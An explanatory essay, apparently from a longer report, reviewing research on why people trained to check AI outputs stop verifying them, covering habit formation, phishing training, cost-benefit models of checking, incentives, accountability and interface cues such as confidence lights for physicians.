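A reviewer might keep checking after training ends because she still wants to and still notices when she should. A habit of opening the first reference would help, but she would have to form it by repeating that step many times in a stable setting, in response to a cue that also occurs in her ordinary work.

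The popular idea that a new habit takes 21 days to form comes from the self-help book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits, four of which measured how long a habit took to form.

| Habit | Time to form |
|---|---|
| Healthy eating | Median 59 days (range 4 to 335) |
| Healthy eating, drinking water or exercise | Median 66 days (range 18 to 254) |
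| Healthy eating and weighing oneself | Mean 91 days |
| Stretching in the morning | Mean 106 days |
| Stretching in the evening | Mean 154 days |

Even these figures may be optimistic. In the first study, only 23 per cent of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit, so the median of 59 days leaves out most of them. The studies mostly relied on people's own ratings of how automatic the behaviour felt, and Singh and colleagues judged 11 of the 20 to have a high risk of bias. Looking up references may also take longer to become a habit than drinking a glass of water, because it is more complicated.

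On the other hand, people form habits faster when they practise more often, and a reviewer may handle dozens of summaries a day. Approving summaries without checking them could become a habit as quickly as checking them.

The setting matters too. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* reports that people who used an app to build new habits found them more automatic when they practised in a stable context. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, a stable context mattered more for handwashing among people who considered it complicated. If the same is true of checking references, a course that uses special practice files on an unfamiliar screen is a poor way to start the habit. Its main cue is the trainer's announcement that some summaries contain fake references, which the reviewer will never hear at work. If she practised on her usual screen, a new summary appearing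 there could become the cue.

### From the course to the job

Work psychologists call the use of training on the job "transfer". Grossman (2011) cites a much-quoted estimate from 1982 that only 10 per cent of spending on training transfers. That is a guess about money, and doesn't mean that one trained reviewer in ten will check. Grossman also cites a more relevant 2003 meta-analysis, in which training had substantially smaller effects on behaviour at work than on tests of learning. A reported correlation of .22 between knowledge transfer and performance concerns organisations rather than individual employees.

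In *Transfer of Training* (2010), Blume, Ford and colleagues combined 89 studies and complained that researchers measured transfer inconsistently and got widely varying results. An employer therefore can't take a standard percentage from this research and apply it to a course for reviewers.

### What people remember after a month or a year

The Ugandan lessons are the best evidence that a skill can last. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 120 schools to teach the lessons or carry on as usual. In nine 80-minute lessons, children aged about 10 to 12 learned, for example, that one person's experience is weak evidence that a treatment works.

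| | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score at the end of term | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Average test score a year later | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| A year later, said they had thought about the basis of the last treatment claim they heard | 53.7% | 48.8% |

The multiple-choice test measured skill. After a year, the taught children still scored almost one standard deviation higher than the others. Only 62 per cent of children in the taught schools and 45 per cent in the other schools took the later test. Even under a very pessimistic assumption about the children who missed it, the taught group's average was 6.4 percentage points higher.

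The last row is closer to unprompted behaviour, although it relies on what children remembered and were willing to say. The difference there is equivalent to only about a tenth of a standard deviation and could be due to chance. At the end of term, taught children were 10.8 percentage points more likely to say they would find out whether a claim was based on research, but a year later the gap was only 2.6 points. Their intention to ask what a claim was based on, whether research or something else, lasted better, with a gap of 8.1 points after a year.

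A similar course in Rwandan secondary schools also had a lasting effect on skill. According to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, 50.5 per cent of students who took the course passed a test a year later, compared with 19.5 per cent of those who didn't. These courses were much longer than the few minutes the Estonian students spent reading about ChatGPT.

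The effects of shorter training tend to fade sooner. In psychology, "inoculation" is training that warns people about misinformation and shows them a weakened example so that they recognise the real thing later. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three kinds of inoculation in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A booster was a second round of training, sometimes different from the first, given eight or nine days later.

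| | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about misleading techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested in the final experiment | 0.23 | 0.44 with the best booster |

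(The paper's discussion says that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, which contradicts the 29-day result in its own final experiment.)

*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier test of an inoculation game. The game's benefit wore off after two months without further help, but remained intact for three months among people who took tests in between.

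All these results come from people who were asked to make a judgement. Maertens and colleagues showed people misleading material and asked what they thought of it, or of the facts it disputed, so nobody had to notice unprompted that something needed judging. The boosters seem to have worked by refreshing people's memory of the lesson. They did not reliably increase people's self-rated motivation to resist misinformation, and a video that only reminded people of the threat improved neither memory nor motivation. A refresher course for reviewers might likewise restore their skill without making them more willing to use it.

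### What employees do when nobody is teaching them

Researchers have found phishing training easier to study at work. Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers send fake ones as a test. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight monthly tests. Software logged who clicked. Employees knew that their employer ran such tests but not when, so the trial measured their unprompted behaviour.

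The medical centre had randomly divided employees into five groups. Anyone who clicked on the fake link saw a page of training in four of the groups and an ordinary error message in the fifth. Across ten different emails, the training groups clicked an average of about 12 per cent of the time and the untrained group about 14 per cent, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2 per cent of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy.

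The trial is better evidence about training as employers usually deliver it than about what good training could achieve. Employees saw the lesson only if they clicked, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24 per cent of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. However, people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

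Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken a compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked. They conclude that the course gives little protection, because a useful one should help most soon after people take it. But they compared people who had taken the course at different times, so a benefit that lasted all year, or one that vanished within days, would produce the same result.

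*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another study of a company's employees, concludes that phishing training works mainly by regularly reminding people of the threat. Employees rarely read the lessons, and even those most easily fooled lacked attention more than knowledge. This seems to conflict with the inoculation experiments, in which reminding people of the threat added little but refreshing their memory helped. The results may differ because someone asked to rate a post is already paying attention, so how well she does depends on what she remembers. An employee clearing her inbox may know what a phishing email looks like but not be thinking about it.

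Regular drills might keep people alert for longer. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of employees who fell for fake emails dropped over a year of drills, from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last three months. But some fake emails are more convincing than others, so a drop over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group that gets the same emails.

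Avoiding a phishing link is also easier than reviewing, because an employee only has to leave the link alone, while a reviewer has to open a source and read it. The Californian trial counted only clicks on fake emails, so it can't show whether trained employees also ignored more of their genuine emails.

### How a run of correct answers wears down a warning

Even a reviewer who finishes a course determined to check may change her mind if the AI keeps being right. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, October 2026) models mathematically how often people check an AI assistant while practising with it, and what they learn from doing so. The people it covers see the assistant's verdict while they judge whether evidence supports a claim, and then read a correct explanation from another source.

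The first part of the theory describes how reliable the assistant seems:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n).

Here ρ₀ is the reliability people were told to expect, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is how many of those proved right. κ is the weight they give to what they were told, measured in verdicts.

Suppose a course tells a reviewer that the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time (ρ₀ = 0.8), and she gives this warning as much weight as ten verdicts (κ = 10). If the AI then gets everything right, after 30 verdicts she puts its reliability at (10 × 0.8 + 30) ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.95.

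In the theory, a reviewer is less likely to check the AI's outputs the more reliable she thinks it is, though Trattner doesn't specify the exact relationship. For illustration, suppose her checking rate is three times the error rate she expects.

| Correct verdicts in a row | Perceived reliability | Error rate she expects | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 30% |
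| 30 | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| 90 | 98% | 2% | 6% |

She gave the warning the weight of ten verdicts, so the error rate she expects halves after ten correct ones. If she had given it the weight of 30, the halving would have taken 30 correct verdicts. If the AI really were wrong 20 per cent of the time, she would continue to expect an error rate of about 20 per cent and check about as often. Mistakes can also make people vigilant again, as they seem to have done in Berlin, where students who had trained with a perfect aid caught up with the others after one failure.

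Checking less is reasonable if the AI has been reliable. But a reviewer who doesn't open the sources can't tell a correct summary from a fake she has missed. She may count both as correct and come to expect fewer errors even while errors are getting through. Trattner's theory doesn't cover this, because it assumes that people learn after every claim whether the verdict was right, and Trattner explicitly excludes everyday oversight.

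The theory's second part is that some questions force people to check. If people only have to give a verdict, they can copy the assistant's. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial was on trained athletes. The assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. People are then asked which change to the trial would alter that verdict. The assistant hasn't given the answer, which is to test the drink on people who rarely exercise, so anyone who answers in earnest has to examine the evidence, however reliable the assistant seems.

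Third, each genuine check strengthens the person's grasp of the rule it uses, such as asking whether a trial studied the right people. The strength fades with time, in roughly this way:

strength = ln(prior knowledge + sum of weight ÷ (time since practice)^decay rate).

The sum includes every claim on which the person practised that rule. A check has a weight of 1, even if the person gets the wrong answer, while reading the explanation without checking has a much smaller weight. Checks spread over several weeks leave a longer-lasting trace than the same number in one sitting.

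Trattner ran the model with 1,000 sets of assumptions about things like how fast people forget. The table shows average checking rates and median gains in accuracy 90 days later, when the simulated people judged new claims without the assistant.

| Practice with an assistant that is | Claims checked | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and described as such | 16% | |
| Always right, but described as sometimes wrong | 40% | 2.4 points |
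| Sometimes wrong, and described as such | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always right, with questions that force a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

These numbers follow from the assumptions of a theory that Trattner has simulated but not tested on people. The theory's most questionable assumption is that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. Someone who doubts the assistant might read the evidence more closely than someone filling in a compulsory answer. Trattner acknowledges this and estimates that a study in which everyone has to check would need about 530 people in each group to rule out even a two-point effect of doubt.

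The theory is also about keeping a skill. Questions that require a reviewer to check the AI's output would give her the most practice, but that doesn't mean she would keep checking after her employer stopped asking them.

### A month of practice with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and afterward judged new items alone. The chatbot was very reliable because the researchers had removed in advance any items it got wrong.

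| | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | 21 points higher on average |
| New items at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | 6.8 points lower (could be chance) |
| New items straight after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | 15.3 points lower |

The drop in accuracy in the last row came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so participants had not just become more willing to believe everything. One participant said the chatbot had done the checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

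This looks like what Trattner's theory would predict for people practising with a highly reliable assistant, but Rani and colleagues had no comparison group that did the same task without a chatbot, so participants may just have become bored with the study. The fall at the start of sessions was smaller and less certain, which suggests that much of the fall later in sessions came from tiredness or temporary reliance on the chatbot. The same group's earlier experiment, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), found no such fall over a single session. Its 80 participants were about 60 per cent accurate at first, 90 per cent with the chatbot, and 60 per cent again on new items without it.

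Participants in both studies were asked to judge every item, so the studies measured skill. The results don't show whether people became less willing to look for evidence in daily life.

Experienced professionals may lose skill too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes during that time may have contributed to the drop. An experiment on a different kind of decision found no loss of skill after people had used AI.

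To separate such effects, Trattner proposes randomly assigning people to four groups. One would practise with an AI that gives its verdict first, one with an AI that shows the evidence first, one without AI, and one would not practise at all. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. To find out whether its reviewers still checked, a publisher would also need to test them with the AI present. It could repeat both the planted fakes and the open hunt six months after the course, with untrained reviewers for comparison.

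## Why might a trained reviewer skip the check, and what changes that?

A trained reviewer may skip a check because the effort would outweigh what she stands to gain. People reject more bad AI advice when researchers pay them for right answers and tell them how they did. They may also check more when the evidence is easy to get to or when they know where the AI tends to fail. Reminders that AI makes mistakes, or that the reviewer is responsible for the result, have weaker and less consistent effects.

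### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that printing a fake citation costs the publisher $500 and that checking a summary takes $5 worth of the reviewer's time. Checking pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking.

If 2 per cent of summaries contain a fake and the reviewer recognises 60 per cent of the fakes she looks into, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 on average, so she should check. The table also covers a lower error rate and a course that raises her recognition rate to 90 per cent.

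| Error rate | Fakes recognised | Value of a check to the publisher | Value to a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| 1% | 60% | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| 1% | 90% | $4.50 | $0.45 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, even the trained reviewer's check is worth less than the $5 it costs, so the publisher should want her to skip it.

The last column is more worrying. A reviewer with a daily quota gives up her own time to check, but perhaps bears only a small part of the loss if a fake gets into print. If she bears a tenth of that loss, she is better off skipping the check in all three cases, including the one in which the publisher would want her to check. With her original skill, about 17 per cent of summaries would have to contain fakes before she was better off checking. Skipping may therefore be a sensible response to the job rather than a character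 flaw.

Skills training can still make people more willing to check. At an error rate of 1.5 per cent, the course would raise a check's value to the publisher from $4.50 to $6.75, which is enough to justify checking. Practice may also make checking quicker. If a check took only $4 worth of the trained reviewer's time, it would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1 per cent.

Learning which summaries to doubt could matter more than either. Suppose 1 in 100 summaries contains a fake, and the reviewer learns to pick out 20 doubtful ones in every 100, which together contain 80 per cent of the fakes. Then 4 per cent of the doubtful summaries contain a fake, so checking one is worth $12 even if she recognises only 60 per cent of fakes. Checking one of the others is worth 75 cents, and before she could tell the two groups apart, no check was worth making.

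Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Leaving aside answers that are partly right, his equations imply that verifying beats accepting when

chance the answer is wrong × chance of noticing × chance of then getting it right > cost of verifying.

The third factor matters for a doctor, who gains less from spotting a wrong diagnosis if she can't find the right one. It matters less for the publisher's reviewer, who can simply reject a summary with a fake citation.

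### Do people check when it would pay?

A reviewer's choice to check depends on the error rate she believes, which may be wrong. In Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, for example, a run of correct answers lowers her estimate. But people also fail to check systems they don't think are very reliable. Students in Skitka's first flight simulation estimated, on average, that the automated aid had given the right direction 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They all remembered that the gauges and map were accurate. Yet they followed most of the aid's wrong directions, and only one person followed none.

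This is consistent with the cost model. The students were steering with a joystick, so even a glance took attention away from steering. They were taking part for course credit, so a wrong response probably had little consequence for them. They also gave their estimates after the session and may have been less suspicious while flying.

That reply may be right, but anyone can explain a skipped check by supposing that it had some cost nobody measured. A better test of the model is to change the cost, the loss or the error rate and see whether people check more. The model also doesn't explain the people in the Berlin experiments who looked at all the evidence and still followed a false diagnosis, since they had already made the effort to check.

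### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

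| First experiment, 359 people | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Their overall confidence averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without a chatbot.

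The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, while those with a chatbot that gave wrong answers got 68 per cent wrong, a difference of 14 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a large effect. Some of those who followed its bad advice may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves.

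Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since relying on a system that is usually better than oneself can be the best policy. The cost model leads to the same conclusion. Surrender becomes a problem when the system's errors are common or serious enough to justify a check, or when checking is the reviewer's job.

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, gave only partial protection. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it consulted the chatbot less and did better on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. But once they consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its answer. The trait may therefore help people who can choose whether to ask an AI more than it helps reviewers, who always have the AI's output in front of them.

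The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 per cent). The cost model suggests that a time limit would make people rely on the chatbot more, but consulting it also took time, whereas a rater with a time limit already has the AI's answer on her screen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that short time limits do not harm her work.

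### Paying people to be right

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. The table covers puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
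| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.31 | 1.22 |

People with pay and feedback rejected twice as much of the bad advice and slightly less of the good, so they had become more discriminating, not just more suspicious. This was partly because they worked harder or better on everything, since on a puzzle without the chatbot they were right 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the others.

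The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. In the cost model, pay gives people a larger share of the loss from a mistake, while feedback helps them learn how often the chatbot is wrong, which was about half the time in this experiment. An employer could pay reviewers for accuracy, but it could give them feedback only on planted errors and on outputs it has verified.

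In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, over five experiments, six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. People could answer or say they didn't know. Some could also get advice from an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong about these details. Payment alone had a smaller effect than payment with feedback, but even with both, people followed 58 per cent of the wrong advice they saw. Stronger models often got the details right, so the results don't show how much harm AI advice does in general.

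In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | Right answers with AI, unpaid | Right answers with AI, paid | Right answers without AI, unpaid | "Don't know" with AI, unpaid | "Don't know" with AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 10% | 17% | 28% | 1% | 2% |
| AI on request, reminder of pay at each question | 11% | 16% | 28% | 2% | 8% |
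| AI shown automatically, reminder of pay at each question | 7% | 14% | 27% | 1% | 7% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that payment raised accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for people without AI. Few people knew the answers, so ignoring the AI could have raised accuracy to only about 27 per cent. Payment therefore recovered over a third of the accuracy people had lost by having the AI.

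Marcoccia and colleagues found that people used their own judgement more when they had a reason to, and concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". The results partly support this conclusion. Paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones. When the advice appeared automatically, they still gave twice as many right answers, so they must have overridden it more.

It is less clear that unwillingness caused the remaining errors. In the version with reminders and AI on request, paid participants with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents. Participants could have avoided any loss by saying "I don't know" every time, but someone who believed the AI was usually right had good reason to expect a profit. In that case, the problem was a wrong belief about the AI's error rate, which a bigger reward might not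 correct.

The film questions also can't show whether payment made people better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was nearly always wrong, so anyone who rejected more of its advice, for any reason, would tend to do better. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked for the answers elsewhere.

### Making people answer for the result

An employer can also increase a reviewer's share of the loss by holding her accountable. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, as evidence that holding people accountable for accuracy leads them to rely less on an automated aid and make fewer commission errors.

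Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers looked at the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

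Perhaps pilots already answer to their airline, the regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's demand adds little. The difference between the pilots is harder to interpret. A sense of accountability may have led them to check, or conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. A pilot who had just double-checked everything might also be more likely to call herself accountable. Pilots' accounts of their own decisions were not fully reliable, since they tended to "remember" seeing instrument readings they had expected but that were never there.

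Simply telling people that they are responsible may do little to make them check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some were also told that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about errors verified the recommendations more intensively, but those told they were responsible did not. In the cost model, information about errors can raise the error rate people expect, while a sentence about responsibility doesn't change the loss they bear.

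People who verified more also chose more suitable applicants. That is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that more checking produced the better choices.

What reviewers are held accountable for may also matter. Many researchers who study judgement prefer to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for the results, because worrying about results can make people anxious and less thoughtful. A publisher following that advice would ask its reviewer to record which sources she consulted and what she found in them, instead of just counting the fakes she missed. The record would also show whether she had opened a source without reading it.

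Serious penalties don't stop everyone from skipping the check. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-invented citations, yet a public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations by May 2026 (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*). The database leaves out the lawyers who checked, so it doesn't show that penalties fail. Some who didn't check may have thought invented citations were too rare to worry about.

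### What colleagues do

Reviewers also learn from one another. In Biswas's simulation, people can see how often their colleagues accept the AI's answers unchecked, which makes doing the same more attractive. An index of the simulated people's reliance on wrong answers was about 0.30 without this influence and about 0.51 with it. Letting people see their colleagues verifying answers reversed the effect.

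These figures come from Biswas's assumptions, not from observations of real offices. But the mechanism is plausible, so training reviewers one at a time could disappoint. A reviewer who returns from a course to a team that approves summaries in seconds will look slow if she opens the sources. The publisher could count checks as part of the day's work and make them visible to the team, though reviewers might then click on sources for show.

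### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can arrange the task so that reviewers have to think, instead of giving them more reason to check. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on nutrition choices. One design required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others made them wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

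People followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than with simple explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. People with a higher need for cognition benefited more on average, so the designs did least for those who were probably least inclined to think without them. A design can make someone write down an answer, but it can't make them think carefully about it or reconsider it when the AI disagrees.

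If the publisher had its reviewer judge first, she would read the source and note its main finding before opening the AI's summary. She could then look more closely wherever the two disagreed, which would help a reviewer who is willing to check but rarely notices when she should. But she would have to do this for every summary. If only 1 per cent contained errors and the work cost $5 each time, the publisher would spend more than it saved.

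Making AI advice harder to use can also reduce reliance on good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. One version left the answer implicit, so people had to work it out. Two others added a standing disclaimer or highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high. Each change reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the changes generally did not help people rely on the model more appropriately, and some people became more confident after relying on it badly.

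### Warnings and explanations

General warnings have a poor record. Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect, and Blanchard and colleagues report that a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment they describe, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced them just as much.

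More specific information looks more promising than a general warning. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI system tended to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three tasks. In the cost model, such a description raises the error rate people expect for some outputs without raising it for all of them, which a general warning can't do.

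Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. They find that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few directly measure scepticism or verification. A warning that made people check more often without catching more errors would therefore look like a failure in most of these studies. Kupfer and colleagues did measure verification, which may be why the information about errors they tested looks more effective than most warnings.

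In a 2025 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, adding explanations to an AI's answers led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, possibly because an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Source citations, which do make answers easier to check, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

### Bringing the evidence closer

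Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much different kinds of evidence help people judge AI-generated answers. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. To check an answer, people could open the full article, the three passages most relevant to the answer, or another AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

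The first row of the table comes from Irons and colleagues. The others are estimates from the average accuracy and acceptance rates they report.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |

The three kinds of evidence left people about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but changed how readily they accepted an answer. People with the passages rejected more answers, both right and wrong, perhaps because they were reluctant to accept an answer that three paragraphs didn't fully confirm. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly everything and missed more than half of the errors. For a publisher that most wants to keep fakes out of print, the passages would be a much better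 choice than the explanation.

The passages also saved time. If the cost of a check fell by the same proportion as the time, it would drop from $5 to about $3.60. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a check is worth $4.50 if the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of fakes and $3 if the reviewer recognises 60 per cent, so only the first would be worth its cost. Training and better tools together could therefore justify checking when neither would alone.

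But the experiment doesn't show that people check more often when evidence is easier to reach. Irons and colleagues wanted to know how people used the evidence, so they excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened it. The passages also came from a search for text resembling the AI's answer, so they could leave out something important elsewhere in the article. For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article tended to be more accurate than those with the passages, although that difference could be due to chance.

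### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi's team tested a cue that tells people when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training did much the same task as in the team's earlier trial, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations were seriously wrong for three of the six patients. This time, the researchers randomly assigned some of the physicians to see two additional cues.

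One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the colour:

- red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent
- green if it was 100 per cent

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, wrong advice in half the cases lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points after adjustment. If the two trials are comparable, the cues recovered about half of that loss. All the physicians already had AI training, so the result also suggests that changing the screen can help with a problem that training did not fix.

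The published summary doesn't give separate results for cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in those cases. The cues might also have made physicians doubt some good recommendations, in which case the benefit on the bad ones would be larger but partly offset by a loss on the good ones. Still, a light that changes colour can at least direct doubt towards particular recommendations, which a constant warning can't.

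How well the lights work in a hospital would depend on how well the three models recognise ChatGPT's real mistakes. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which was in effect judging advice from a related model. The researchers also inserted the errors deliberately, and an AI may spot those more easily than mistakes it would make itself. If all three models were wrong in the same way, the light could be green when a physician most needed to check.

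A higher score also doesn't show that the physicians scrutinised the advice more. A physician who rejects every recommendation with a red light and accepts every one with a green light has replaced one automated judgement with another. To measure scrutiny, the researchers would need to record what physicians looked up after seeing each colour, and include some errors with a green light and some good advice with a red one.

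### Did any of these changes build a disposition?

None of these experiments shows that people became more disposed to check. Shaw and Nave measured people's choices while paying them and giving them feedback, and the physicians worked through all six cases in a single session of about 75 minutes. Someone who checks because she will earn 20 cents, or because a light is red, may stop when the money or the light goes away. This matters little if the employer can keep the arrangement in place, since catching an error is just as valuable whatever her reason for checking.

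The pilots who felt accountable came closest to having a disposition to check, because they double-checked more whether or not Mosier and colleagues had made them accountable. But the researchers did not create that feeling, and how an employer could instil it remains unknown.

Some aids might even make reviewers less willing to check. A physician who has seen a hundred green lights, all beside good advice, has little reason to examine the advice beside the next one, and little practice in noticing errors herself. A hospital could test for this by turning the lights off for a random half of its physicians after several months and planting errors in the advice that both groups receive. It would also need a third group of physicians who had never had the lights, to show whether having had them made physicians check more or less once they were gone.
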